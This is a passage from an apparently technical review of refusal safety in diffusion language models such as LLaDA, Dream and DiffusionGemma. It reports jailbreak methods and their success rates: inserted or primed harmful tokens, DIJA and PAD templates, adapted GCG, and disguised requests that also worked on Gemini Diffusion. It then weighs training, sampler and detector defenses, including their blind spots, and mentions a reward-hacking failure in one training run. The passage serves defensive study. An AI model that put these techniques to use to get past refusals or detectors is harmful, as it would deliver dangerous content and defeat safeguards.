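The control would be a version of Gemma 4 fine-tuned on the same data as DiffusionGemma, for the same number of tokens and with the same rewards, but still trained to predict the next token. Without this control, a tester would attribute a 3-point increase entirely to learning to denoise, even if 2 of those points would have occurred anyway.

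Google DeepMind could run all four, since it has the training data. Anyone with suitable hardware could run the other three, because both models' weights are public. Outside researchers could run the complete test on a smaller scale by applying Peng and colleagues' method to a safety-trained Qwen model, with a control trained on the same text.

Changing the decoder alters both the direction of attention and the order in which the model generates tokens. An extra diffusion run could separate the two effects by committing tokens one at a time from left to right while keeping attention bidirectional. If the harmful rate stayed at 9%, the generation order would not be the cause.

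Comparisons between autoregressive and diffusion decoding also need matched temperatures. DiffusionGemma's sampler lowers the temperature from 0.8 to 0.4 during denoising, then returns the most likely token at each position. If a model at a temperature of 1 begins with a refusal 90% of the time and a compliant word 10% of the time, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the compliant word's share to 1.2%. A tester who used a temperature of 1 for autoregressive decoding and the default settings for diffusion could mistake this drop for a safety benefit of diffusion.

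All runs should use the same prompts, for example from StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and XSTest, with reasoning both on and off. With reasoning off, a refusal fits easily into one block, so the whole decision about whether to refuse happens during denoising. With reasoning on, the model may make that decision several blocks before it answers, and the result would depend less on diffusion.

The judge's input should not identify the model or decoder that produced an answer, and people should check a sample of the judge's decisions. The judge needs a separate category for broken text, since DiffusionGemma occasionally repeats a word endlessly, and such an answer is neither harmful nor a refusal. It should also score compliance separately from detail. DiffusionGemma's answers tend to be shorter, so a judge that checked only for detailed instructions might rate them as safer even if the model complied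 just as often.

Small benchmarks would miss moderate changes. A tester would need about 1,140 independent answers from each run to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 2% to 4% at the 5% significance level. Using the same prompts in every run would reduce this number somewhat. Drawing several answers to each prompt would help less than adding prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

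## Interventions during denoising

Instruction-tuned diffusion language models refuse most plain harmful requests. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the base and instruct versions of LLaDA and Dream on StrongREJECT, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The LLaDA base model gave harmful answers to 86.3% of the requests, and the instruct model to 1.3%. For Dream, the rate fell from 66.5% to 1.9%. LLaDA is the clearer case because its developers trained it from scratch as a diffusion model, while Dream started from autoregressive weights.

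Instruction tuning also teaches a model to answer questions in a chat format, so the drop does not measure the effect of safety data alone. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon et al., 2025) notes that the developers of these models have not published how they aligned them. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (Yamabe and Sakuma, 2025) describes a third diffusion model, MMaDA MixCoT, as unaligned. It gave harmful answers to 79.7% of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, compared with 2.0% for LLaDA's instruct model. This suggests that learning to follow instructions is not enough to make a diffusion model refuse, and that LLaDA's training probably included refusals.

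The low rates depend on the test. On HarmBench, Wang and colleagues found that LLaDA gave harmful answers to 28.8% of requests and Dream to 10.0%. On JailbreakBench, they found a rate of 1% for LLaDA, but *A Fragile Guardrail* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 15%. In that paper, LLaDA wrote 128 tokens in 32 denoising steps, or about four tokens per step, which may have made harmful answers more likely. The paper also used a different judge, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

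### Inserting a sentence before denoising starts

With a masked diffusion model, researchers can test separately whether refusal depends on when a token is fixed or on its position in the output. A prefill attack on an autoregressive model cannot separate these effects, because the model fixes tokens in the order they appear.

Wang and colleagues placed a short sentence in an otherwise masked response of 128 tokens, then let the model fill in the rest. The model could not change the sentence, which either agreed to help or refused. The researchers also varied the sentence's position. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on StrongREJECT.

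| Model and inserted sentence | None | At the start | 12.5% in | 25% in | 50% in | 75% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA instruct, compliant | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream instruct, compliant | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

A compliant sentence placed three quarters of the way through the response raised LLaDA's harmful rate from 1.3% to 29.7%, so the opening is not the only part that affects safety. Wang and colleagues call this shallow-step alignment, meaning that safety depends heavily on the tokens a model commits in the earliest denoising steps, even if they are not at the start of the response.

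Position still matters a great deal, especially for Dream, where the same late sentence raised the rate only from 1.9% to 5.1%. Dream may have kept some left-to-right tendency from the autoregressive model it came from, but this is a guess, since the two models differ in many other ways.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the late effect is specific to diffusion. In one published example, LLaDA wrote a refusal before the inserted sentence and harmful instructions after it. An autoregressive model might do the same if someone let it write 96 tokens of refusal and then inserted a compliant sentence, but Wang and colleagues tested only diffusion models. Placing the sentence further to the right also leaves less room for instructions after it. Fewer than 32 tokens remain at the last position, which could explain part of the decline across the table.

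Starting the response with a refusal cut the LLaDA base model's rate of harmful responses from 86.3% to 7.7%, much as it did for the autoregressive base models that Qi and colleagues tested. Placing the refusal later in the response protected less, partly because the model could write harmful text before it.

### How quickly the early steps lose their influence

Jeung and colleagues looked for shallow alignment without inserting anything into the model's answers. They revealed harmful answers to 150 requests one token at a time. At each step, they measured the KL divergence between the predictions of LLaDA's instruct and base models for the next token to be revealed. The divergence was high in the first steps and then fell quickly.

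The same decline occurred whether the tokens were revealed from left to right, in order of confidence, or at random. The random order is the most informative because its early tokens can be anywhere in the response. But some decline would occur even if safety training affected every step equally. Once most of an answer is visible, both models can guess the missing words, so their predictions will tend to agree.

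In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave LLaDA's instruct model disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and forced the first word of the response to be "Sorry" at different points in a 64-step run. Forcing the word early lowered attack success by 22.6 percentage points more than forcing it midway. On direct harmful requests, forcing the response to begin with "Sure" from the start raised attack success by 76.9 percentage points.

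Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in which the model's predictions determined the position. At a given step, they committed "sorry" or "can't" if either was the model's top prediction at any masked position. In the base models, this made little difference after about step 8. In the instruct models, the benefit had mostly disappeared by steps 16 to 32. The intervention did nothing if the model no longer predicted either word, so late interventions may look weak partly because fewer of them took place.

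### Refusals that appear and then disappear

A diffusion model may predict a refusal and still give a harmful answer, because the sampler does not commit every prediction. To see how often this happens, Wang and colleagues listed words that instruction tuning had made more likely in response to harmful requests, excluding words that were also common in answers to programming problems. They recorded whether any listed word became the top prediction at one of the first 16 positions, and whether the sampler committed it.

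| Answers | Refusal word predicted | Refusal word committed | Average persistence, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 |

Persistence is the longest run of steps before commitment in which the total probability of the listed words stayed above a threshold. In unsafe answers, the refusal words usually stopped being the most probable before the sampler could fix them in place.

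The high commitment rate for safe answers is unsurprising, since nearly all of them used a stock refusal. A refusal word also briefly ranked first in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but this may overstate how often the model was close to refusing. The list of refusal words for LLaDA includes ordinary words such as "but", "information" and "provide", and filtering it against programming answers would not necessarily remove words that are common in other harmless text. The difference in persistence is better evidence, because a word that ranked first by chance would probably not stay likely for 20 steps.

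The rule for choosing which predictions to commit can also make refusals less likely. Li and colleagues found that disguised requests made refusal words and compliant words likely at the same time, in different positions. The usual sampler keeps the most confident predictions, so it can pass over "sorry" for a slightly more confident compliant word elsewhere. When the researchers chose positions at random instead, attack success on WildJailbreak fell by about 10 points, but the text became less fluent. A sampler setting that developers normally choose for quality can therefore change how safe a model is, even when its weights stay the same.

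### Priming with a few harmful tokens

Yamabe and Sakuma measured how many tokens it takes to turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Partway through denoising, they replaced the model's predicted response with a harmful one written by another model. The sampler then randomly re-masked most of it and continued as usual. For a 128-token response denoised over 128 steps, intervening at step 1 leaves one token of the harmful answer unmasked, and intervening at step 16 leaves about 16.

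The table gives the percentage of answers to JailbreakBench that GPT-4o judged harmful. LLaDA 1.5 is a version of LLaDA with additional preference tuning.

| Step of intervention | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| 1 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 44.0 | 35.0 | 93.7 |
| 8 | 68.7 | 62.0 | 94.7 |
| 16 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 98.3 |
| 32 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 99.0 |

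One token in a random position was enough to make LLaDA comply with 17.3% of the requests, though the paper's text gives the figure as 21%. Yamabe and Sakuma call this effect the priming vulnerability. The extra preference tuning in LLaDA 1.5 made little difference, though that tuning may not have focused on safety.

Later interventions did more damage in this test, whereas earlier ones had more effect in the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. The results are compatible because later interventions in this test also insert more tokens. By step 32, the researchers had supplied about a quarter of the harmful answer themselves, so the judge's verdict may partly reflect that text. This objection applies much less to the single-token result.

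Yamabe and Sakuma trace the weakness to training that teaches the model to produce a safe response only from a fully masked start. This needs qualifying for supervised refusal training, because masked diffusion training also has the model complete partly masked responses. Those responses are always refusals, though, so the model gets no practice at refusing when a visible word belongs to a harmful answer.

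A smaller test by Yamabe and Sakuma supports this explanation. They inserted one word into the middle of LLaDA's response to a single harmful request and measured the total probability of common refusal phrases. Words that suggest a continuing answer, such as "Finally", and some unrelated words, such as "mountain", lowered it sharply. Words naming weapons often had little effect. Refusals often mention the weapon in the request but rarely contain unrelated words like "mountain", so the model may stop refusing because the text no longer resembles the refusals it learned, whether or not the inserted word is harmful.

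Most of these interventions require control over the denoising process, which a user of a hosted chatbot does not normally have. Yamabe and Sakuma therefore also tested GCG, an automated attack that changes only the prompt. A version using the standard probability estimate for diffusion models succeeded on 20.0% of requests to LLaDA, while a version aimed at the first denoising step succeeded on 58.0% and ran about 20 times as fast. For LLaDA 1.5, the rates were 12.5% and 49.5%. An attacker can thus exploit the early steps without controlling them directly, although GCG needs the model's weights to calculate gradients.

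### When denoising makes an answer safer

He et al. argue that denoising also protects diffusion models. They took several attacks designed for autoregressive models and tested them on LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream. Every attack succeeded less often on these models than on GPT-4o, an autoregressive OpenAI model. GCG succeeded only 16% of the time on LLaDA 1.5. In some runs, the model predicted "Sure" in the early steps but ended with a refusal.

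They attribute this to what they call stepwise reduction. Let Dₜ be the probability that the text is unsafe when t denoising steps remain. They assume that each step reduces it by some factor aₜ below 1:

Dₜ₋₁ ≤ aₜ · Dₜ.

The final probability D₀ is then at most Dₜ multiplied by all the remaining factors. If an attack makes the text unsafe with a probability of 80%, and each of the 32 remaining steps multiplies that probability by at most 0.95, the final probability is at most 15.5%.

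This inequality is an assumption about how the models behave, and it gives no useful protection when the factors are close to 1, as they were in the priming experiments. LLaDA still gave harmful answers 88.7% of the time after an intervention at step 16, with 112 steps left to recover, so the product of the remaining factors must have been at least 0.887.

Both results can be true because an early "Sure" can disappear while it is only a prediction, but not once the sampler has committed it. A refusal can disappear in the same way, as happened in most of the unsafe answers that Wang and colleagues traced. Denoising therefore gives the model more chances to revise an answer, which can make it either safer or less safe.

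He and colleagues support their assumption by sampling ten responses at each step and counting those without a stock refusal phrase. The count fell over the steps for GCG and two other attacks. But an early prediction may be too garbled to contain a recognizable refusal phrase, and this measure would count it as a successful attack, so some of the decline could come from refusals becoming readable.

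A similar doubt applies to the final answers. Under an attack called PAIR, 66% of LLaDA's answers to JailbreakBench avoided stock refusals, but the judge considered only 18% harmful. When an answer was neither a stock refusal nor harmful, LLaDA may have refused in different words, misunderstood the request or lacked the ability to give a harmful answer. GPT-4o is more capable and had different safety training, so comparing it with LLaDA does not isolate the effect of diffusion. GCG's low success rate is also partly due to the attack itself, since it worked much better once Yamabe and Sakuma adapted it.

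Other researchers found much higher rates for some of the same attacks. The table compares results, in percent, for LLaDA's instruct model. PAIR and ReNeLLM were designed for autoregressive models, while DIJA, which fixes part of the response in advance, was designed for diffusion models.

| Study | Plain requests | PAIR | ReNeLLM | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 15 | 18 | 63 | 81 |
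| Jeung and colleagues | 14.6 | 77.5 | 56.5 | 82.9 |
| Yamabe and Sakuma | 2.0 | 44.3 | 92.7 | 92.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.0 | 48.0 | 0.3 | 8.0 |

The studies used different judges, settings and, in some cases, requests. Two people checked Wang and colleagues' DIJA results and labeled 12% and 14% of the answers harmful, compared with the judge's 8%. An overly lenient judge therefore explains only a small part of the gap with the other three studies. The attacks were probably also set up differently. Rates for PAIR range from 18% to 77.5%, so it is too early to call diffusion models generally resistant to attacks made for autoregressive ones.

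### A disguise that denoising does not correct

He and colleagues also found a simple class of disguised request that stepwise reduction did not stop. It requires no access to the model's weights or denoising steps. These are the percentages of requests that led to harmful answers:

| Model | JailbreakBench, plain | JailbreakBench, disguised | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
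| LLaDA | 15 | 86 | 22 | 78 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 10 | 87 | 20 | 79 |
| Dream | 0 | 33 | 1 | 14 |

For these requests, the product of the reduction factors was close to 1, so denoising barely lowered the chance of an unsafe answer. The researchers attribute this to the disguise, which hides the harmful purpose, so nothing shifts the model toward a refusal. They also suggest that the model sets the overall structure of its answer early and then fills in the details, which makes the answer hard to change later. The second idea fits the evidence on early commitment, but they present it as a hypothesis.

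The disguise also worked on Gemini Diffusion, a proprietary Google model. He and colleagues tried ten randomly chosen JailbreakBench requests up to five times each and got at least one harmful answer to five of them. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 50% success rate within five attempts would correspond to about 13% per attempt.

Ten requests are enough to show that the model can fail in this way, but the true failure rate under the same procedure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The model had no public API, so the researchers tested it by hand and could not run more requests. Some attempts also triggered a filter, so the result reflects the whole service and not only the model's own refusals. The result does not show that diffusion caused the failures, because the researchers did not run the same test on a comparable autoregressive Gemini model.

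### Comparison with autoregressive prefills

Autoregressive and diffusion models both have trouble refusing once part of a harmful answer is in place, and for much the same reason. Their training examples contain complete refusals but rarely a response that starts to comply and then stops. Developers who reuse an autoregressive model's safety training method for a diffusion model should therefore expect the diffusion model to learn to refuse but to have the same weakness.

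The problem is broader in some respects for diffusion models. A harmful token anywhere in the response can do damage, so checking that the response opens with a refusal is not enough. Safety also depends on the order in which the sampler is set to commit tokens. A refusal can fail even after the model has begun to predict it, which has no exact parallel in autoregressive sampling.

Jeung and colleagues describe shallow alignment as even more severe in diffusion models, but the numbers do not establish this. A compliant opening led LLaDA to answer 93.9% of requests harmfully. Qi and colleagues tested autoregressive models with different requests, judges and prefills, so their rates are not comparable with this one. Running the same test with both decoders of a Nemotron Diffusion model would be a fairer comparison.

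All these results come from masked diffusion models, except for the ten requests to Gemini Diffusion. Most of the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most of the answers were 128 tokens long. Larger models may recognize disguised requests more reliably. They may also reason at length before answering, which would give them more chances to recover from a bad token or to go wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to newer and more complex designs.

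DiffusionGemma is an example of such a design. Its sampler can revise a block until the block is finished, so a harmful token inserted for a single step might disappear at the next one. Priming within a block could then be much weaker than in LLaDA, but a finished harmful block could still influence all later blocks. Researchers could test both predictions by inserting harmful text for one step in some runs and as a finished block in others.

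## Trials of training and decoding made for diffusion models

Ordinary refusal training gives a diffusion model no practice at refusing once part of a harmful answer is in place. Some researchers have tried to supply that practice with new training methods. Others have changed the sampler so that early refusals survive, or built detectors that use the model's predictions. All the remedies described here were tested on masked diffusion models, in which a token never changes once it is committed.

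### Training from a contaminated start

Yamabe and Sakuma point out that ordinary safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer r to a request x from only one starting point:

p(r | x, every position masked).

After a priming attack, the probability that the model gives response r to prompt x is p(r | x, s), where s is a partial response that already contains some tokens of r. Lowering p(r | x) does not necessarily lower p(r | x, s).

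Recovery alignment takes a harmful request and a harmful answer from BeaverTails, a public dataset, masks most of the answer, and has the diffusion model fill in the masked tokens. A reward model rates the finished response for safety and usefulness, and reinforcement learning adjusts the diffusion model's weights to raise that rating. The visible tokens stay in the response, so the model has to learn to write a refusal around them. Over 2,500 training steps, the method gradually leaves more of the harmful answer visible. When it left too much visible, training ended in reward hacking, and the model wrote meaningless responses.

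The table shows the percentage of JailbreakBench requests that LLaDA answered harmfully, as judged by GPT-4o. The control used the same reward model and algorithm as recovery alignment, but every response started fully masked. PAD is an attack that places "Step 1:" and "Step 2:" in an otherwise masked response.

| Attack | Original | DPO | Control | Recovery alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
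| Harmful tokens inserted at step 1 | 17.3 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Harmful tokens inserted at step 4 | 44.0 | 26.0 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Harmful tokens inserted at step 16 | 88.7 | 81.7 | 76.7 | 8.3 |
| Harmful tokens inserted at step 32 | 96.7 | 95.3 | 92.3 | 50.7 |
| PAD | 67.3 | 35.3 | 40.7 | 1.0 |
| DIJA | 92.0 | 88.0 | 82.3 | 35.7 |
| GCG aimed at the first step | 58.0 | 46.3 | 25.0 | 11.3 |
| PAIR | 44.3 | 31.3 | 26.3 | 10.0 |
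| ReNeLLM | 92.7 | 88.3 | 75.7 | 72.3 |

The control shows that the contaminated starts account for most of the improvement against inserted tokens. They made little difference against ReNeLLM, which disguises the request. A model that doesn't detect harmful text won't recover from it. Protection was also weaker for MMaDA, which began with little safety training. Its rate of harmful responses to plain requests fell from 79.7% to 3.3%, but DIJA attacks still succeeded 70.0% of the time.

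None of these attacks was designed to counter recovery alignment. An attacker who knew about it and could control denoising would insert more tokens or insert them later, and the result at step 32 suggests this would often work. By that step, about a quarter of the response is fixed, and Yamabe and Sakuma consider it practically impossible to write a safe response that fits so many harmful tokens.

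Average accuracy on 11 ability benchmarks rose only from 52.2% to 52.6%, but the score on HumanEval, the programming test, fell from 22.0% to 17.1%, while the score on a test of truthfulness rose. The main results do not include over-refusal, which is a notable omission because the training used only harmful requests.

### Training the middle of the response

In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) propose training the middle of the response instead of its opening. They argue that the middle matters more for safety and is hard for attackers to reach.

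For the first claim, Xie and colleagues inserted phrases at five positions in LLaDA's responses and found that later insertions led to more harmful answers. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that a compliant sentence does the most damage at the start. The difference may be due to wording, because Wang and colleagues used the same sentence at every position, while Xie and colleagues used a phrase of agreement at the start and a phrase such as "The next step is" further on.

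The evidence for the second claim is stronger. A GCG attack succeeded 33% of the time when it tried to force a phrase of agreement at the first token, but only 2% of the time when it tried to force a continuing phrase at the thirtieth. Xie and colleagues attribute this to LLaDA's tendency to fill in responses roughly from left to right, although its design allows any order. But their attacker can only write prompts, and one who can insert tokens directly can place them in the middle as easily as at the start.

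Ordinary refusal training teaches a complete refusal that begins at the first token. Middle-token alignment rewards the model for a refusal sentence anywhere between the 20th and 60th tokens, whatever comes before it. For a safe sentence s₊ and a harmful sentence s₋, the reward is

R = max log p(s₊ at position k) − max log p(s₋ at position k),

where each maximum is over the positions k in that window. Training maximizes R minus 0.05 times the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the model. Each safe sentence ends with the token that marks the end of a text, so the response stops early even if its opening complied.

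Xie and colleagues tested eight prompt-based attacks on LLaDA. On AdvBench requests, the average attack success rate, as scored by their own judge, was 73% for the original model and 7% after middle-token alignment. The same training aimed at the opening tokens lowered it only to 30%. This is good evidence that the choice of position matters, at least against prompt-based attacks. Middle-token alignment did worst against attacks that hide the request in a metaphor or spread it over several simple questions, with success rates of up to 14.7% on HarmBench.

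Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew which tokens the method protects. When the researchers aimed three of the attacks at the middle of the response, success rates stayed between 3.8% and 5.1%. The method was much less effective against attackers who insert tokens. When Yamabe and Sakuma applied it to LLaDA and inserted harmful tokens at step 16, the model still gave harmful answers 79.7% of the time, and DIJA succeeded 86.7% of the time.

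Accuracy fell slightly, from 69.8% to 68.3% on school mathematics and from 32.8% to 30.4% on programming. As with recovery alignment, the training used only harmful requests, and the main results leave out over-refusal. In some of the successful defenses, the model began by complying, refused partway through and then became incoherent.

### Training refusal at any position

Jeung and colleagues keep the usual masked diffusion loss but change what the model has to predict. Ordinary refusal training hides some tokens of a refusal and teaches the model to restore them. Their method, A2D, hides some tokens of a harmful answer and teaches the model to predict the end-of-text token at every hidden position. The loss on a harmful answer is the sum of

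−log p(end | x, visible tokens of the harmful answer)

over the hidden positions. Safe responses, including refusals of harmful requests, keep the ordinary loss. The share of hidden tokens varies at random, so the model sees harmful answers at every stage of completion and with gaps in every part.

A model trained this way only has to stop adding to harmful words, whereas under recovery alignment it has to compose a refusal around them. The user may therefore get an empty or truncated response instead of an explanation.

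In the table, attack success is the average over plain HarmBench requests and four attacks. Compliance is the share of 70 long OR-Bench prompts that the model answered, where higher is better. OR-Bench is a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. All figures are percentages.

| Model and measure | Original | Ordinary refusal training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, attack success | 60.2 | 51.5 | 6.8 |
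| LLaDA 1.5, attack success | 58.4 | 49.6 | 9.1 |
| Dream, attack success | 40.2 | 36.4 | 2.8 |
| LLaDA, compliance | 55.7 | 25.7 | 47.1 |
| LLaDA 1.5, compliance | 45.7 | 28.6 | 54.3 |
| Dream, compliance | 14.3 | 4.3 | 12.9 |

A2D improved safety far more than extra refusal training did, with less over-refusal. The largest change was against DIJA, whose success rate on LLaDA fell from 82.9% to 1.3%, while ordinary refusal training left it at 79.6%. The protection also held when the researchers changed the order in which the sampler commits tokens. PAIR succeeded most often against left-to-right decoding, at 22.5% on LLaDA, compared with 71.3% before A2D.

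Jeung and colleagues report no refusals on XSTest. On the 70 longer prompts, however, LLaDA complied with six fewer after the new training, and Dream with one fewer. Dream already refused most of these prompts before the training. Ability changed little. On LLaDA, the mathematics score fell from 41.4% to 40.6%, and the coding score rose from 32.6% to 35.0%.

As a harder test, the researchers gave each model a harmful answer with one sentence missing. A2D kept the attack's success rate near zero on all three models. But this attack did not exploit A2D's dependence on a single token, the end-of-text token. Someone who controls decoding could forbid that token, forcing the sampler to choose the next most likely one. A2D's loss on harmful answers does not train the model to make that second choice safe. The main experiments do not cover this attack, which would be easy to run on an open model.

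A2D looks stronger than recovery alignment against DIJA on JailbreakBench, where the attack's success rate on LLaDA was 1.3% with A2D and 35.7% with recovery alignment. However, the two papers used different settings, and neither tested the other's method.

### Changing what the sampler commits

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the sampler. Wang and colleagues had found that refusal words often become likely in the first steps and fade before the sampler commits them. Their remedy, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, watches the first eight positions during the first eight steps. It commits the most likely refusal word at a position if three conditions hold for three steps in a row:

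- The total probability of the listed refusal words exceeds a threshold, which is 0.6% for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream.
- That total exceeds the probability of compliance words such as "sure" by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- At least one refusal word is among the ten most likely tokens.

The rule can add at most two words to a response. The model then fills in the rest as usual, with the refusal words as context.

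The benefits are smaller than those of A2D. On plain HarmBench requests, the harmful rate fell from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. With DIJA applied to the same benchmark, it fell from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% for Dream. On StrongREJECT, LLaDA did worse by about one answer. Two people checked the DIJA answers on JailbreakBench and found that the harmful share fell from 14% to 7% for LLaDA and from 12% to 8% for Dream.

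The rule barely affected accuracy on school mathematics or news classification. But neither test contains requests that resemble dangerous ones, and a threshold of 0.6% could be easy to exceed when a harmless request mentions a weapon or a poison. An over-refusal benchmark would show whether the rule blocks such requests. The settings also need care, because accuracy on news classification fell from 82.2% to 77.2% when Wang and colleagues watched 64 positions instead of eight.

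PAIR, which rewrites its prompt based on the model's answers, succeeded 36% of the time with the rule and 48% without it. PAIR has no information about the rule. An attacker who knew the rule could ask the model to begin with ten fixed words, which would push any refusal past the eighth position.

DiffuGuard changes the sampling too. Its developers had found that committing positions at random made LLaDA safer. DiffuGuard also includes a check for inserted text, which Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested separately in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*. The check runs the model on the input as received and on the plain request with an empty response, then measures how much the model's average internal states differ between the two runs.

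Bach and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.00 for this check on PAD and DIJA. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On attacks that leave the starting response blank, the check scored about 0.5 because its two inputs are identical. None of the harmless prompts contained inserted text, so the check may have reached 1.00 by detecting templates rather than harm. A user who asked the model to fill in a harmless form might also trigger it.

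### The safety energy gap

Bach and colleagues propose detectors of their own, based on how strongly a model leans toward refusing. For a request x and a partly masked response s, they define the safety energy gap as

log [ p(final response is safe | x, s) / p(final response is harmful | x, s) ].

The gap is positive while a safe response is more likely. The word "energy" in its name comes from a proof by other researchers that masked diffusion follows a path of least kinetic energy, which measures how fast the predicted probabilities change. That energy describes the path of ordinary denoising. Unlike the energy in an energy-based model, the gap is not something the system was built to minimize, and no sampler computes it or searches for a response that lowers it.

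Nobody can compute the gap exactly, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible response. Bach and colleagues assume that the positions are independent given the current text, and replace the gap with the sum of

log [ probability of refusal words / probability of compliance words ]

over the masked positions, using lists of 36 refusal tokens and 32 compliance tokens. The network does output a separate distribution for each position, but the final words depend heavily on one another.

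Adding up log-odds across positions can greatly exaggerate the odds of a safe response. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, and fills every position with a refusal word when it refuses and a compliance word when it complies. The true odds are 9 to 1. Each position also gives odds of 9 to 1, but adding the log-odds of 128 positions gives odds of about 10¹²² to 1. Averaging the log-odds avoids this exaggeration and is still useful for ranking prompts, but the average is not a probability of safety. Most words in a real refusal are also on neither the refusal list nor the compliance list.

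The first detector compares the two groups of words while the response is still fully masked. A high ratio of refusal to compliance means the model has recognized a harmful request. On direct harmful requests, the AUROC was 0.86 for LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 and 0.90 for Dream, though other tables in the paper give 0.94 for LLaDA and 0.96 for Dream on what appears to be the same comparison. This detector is most useful when an attacker inserts tokens later, because the request is unchanged and still gives a high ratio. Among plain requests, it mostly flags those the model was already likely to refuse.

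It misses attacks that insert text before the first step, such as PAD and DIJA, because they make refusal words less likely from the start. The AUROC for DIJA was 0.23 on LLaDA and 0.15 on Dream, which means the attacks usually scored as less harmful than harmless prompts.

Two more detectors therefore track how fast the predictions move. One measures how quickly the scores for the whole vocabulary drift from their initial values during the first half of denoising. The other measures how quickly the gap falls during the first quarter. Bach and colleagues justify them with a bound. Moving the gap from +d to −d in time T takes kinetic energy of at least

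4d² / (T · M · G²),

where M is the largest number of masked positions in that time and G limits how sensitive the gap is to the predictions. A faster crossing or a larger initial gap requires more movement. But template attacks start with a gap near zero, so the bound requires little of them. Harmless responses can also involve fast movement.

The table gives the AUROC of the three detectors combined and the percentage of attacks they flagged with thresholds set for at most 10% false alarms.

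| Attack | LLaDA, AUROC | LLaDA, flagged | Dream, AUROC | Dream, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 0.83 | 78 | 0.86 | 82 |
| Harmful tokens inserted at step 8 | 0.96 | 89 | 0.96 | 96 |
| PAD | 0.87 | 26 | 0.95 | 91 |
| DIJA | 0.87 | 20 | 0.90 | 70 |

Despite its good AUROC, the combined detector missed about three quarters of PAD prompts and four fifths of DIJA prompts on LLaDA. A simple classifier trained on the three signals detected roughly twice as many of each. The share of direct harmful requests flagged on LLaDA fell from 82% with 64-token responses to 32% with 512-token responses. Only 6% were flagged when the prompts were in Chinese and the word lists in English, although LLaDA still refused 73% of those requests. The first detector's AUROC recovered when the lists were rebuilt from the words with the highest probability at the start of denoising on a sample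 of Chinese prompts.

Thresholds that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts flagged at most 4% of the sensitive but harmless prompts in XSTest. But the XSTest prompts contained no templates, so the detectors that track movement may still be responding partly to inserted text, like DiffuGuard's check.

Bach and colleagues also varied the strength of the attacks by using from zero to six step markers in PAD and inserting tokens at steps ranging from 1 to 32. No tested setting, taken as a whole, both evaded all three signals and produced harmful content, although many individual attacks went unflagged at the thresholds in the table. With a single marker, detection on LLaDA fell almost to chance, but the model wrote only a truncated fragment.

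These tests also did not involve an attacker who optimized against the detectors, and Bach and colleagues leave that to future work. Such an attacker might look for a prompt that keeps refusal words unlikely without inserting anything into the response. The disguised requests that worked on LLaDA and Gemini Diffusion are natural candidates, since the model may not identify them as harmful.

### Models that can revise their tokens

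These remedies would need changes for a model like DiffusionGemma, which can replace any token until the block is finished. Recovery might be easier to learn, because the model could replace a harmful word instead of writing around it. Recovery training would have to start from a mixture of harmful and random tokens, since the model doesn't use masks. A2D could teach the model to overwrite the whole block, including any harmful words already there, with end-of-text tokens. Both methods would still have to handle harmful text in an earlier, finished block, which the model cannot change.

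Committing refusal words early would have little effect if the sampler could discard them at the next step. A developer could lock them in place, but the model could then no longer correct a mistaken refusal. The detectors might need new thresholds, because DiffusionGemma's sampler puts fresh random tokens in the uncertain positions at every step, so its predictions may change quickly even when nobody is attacking it.
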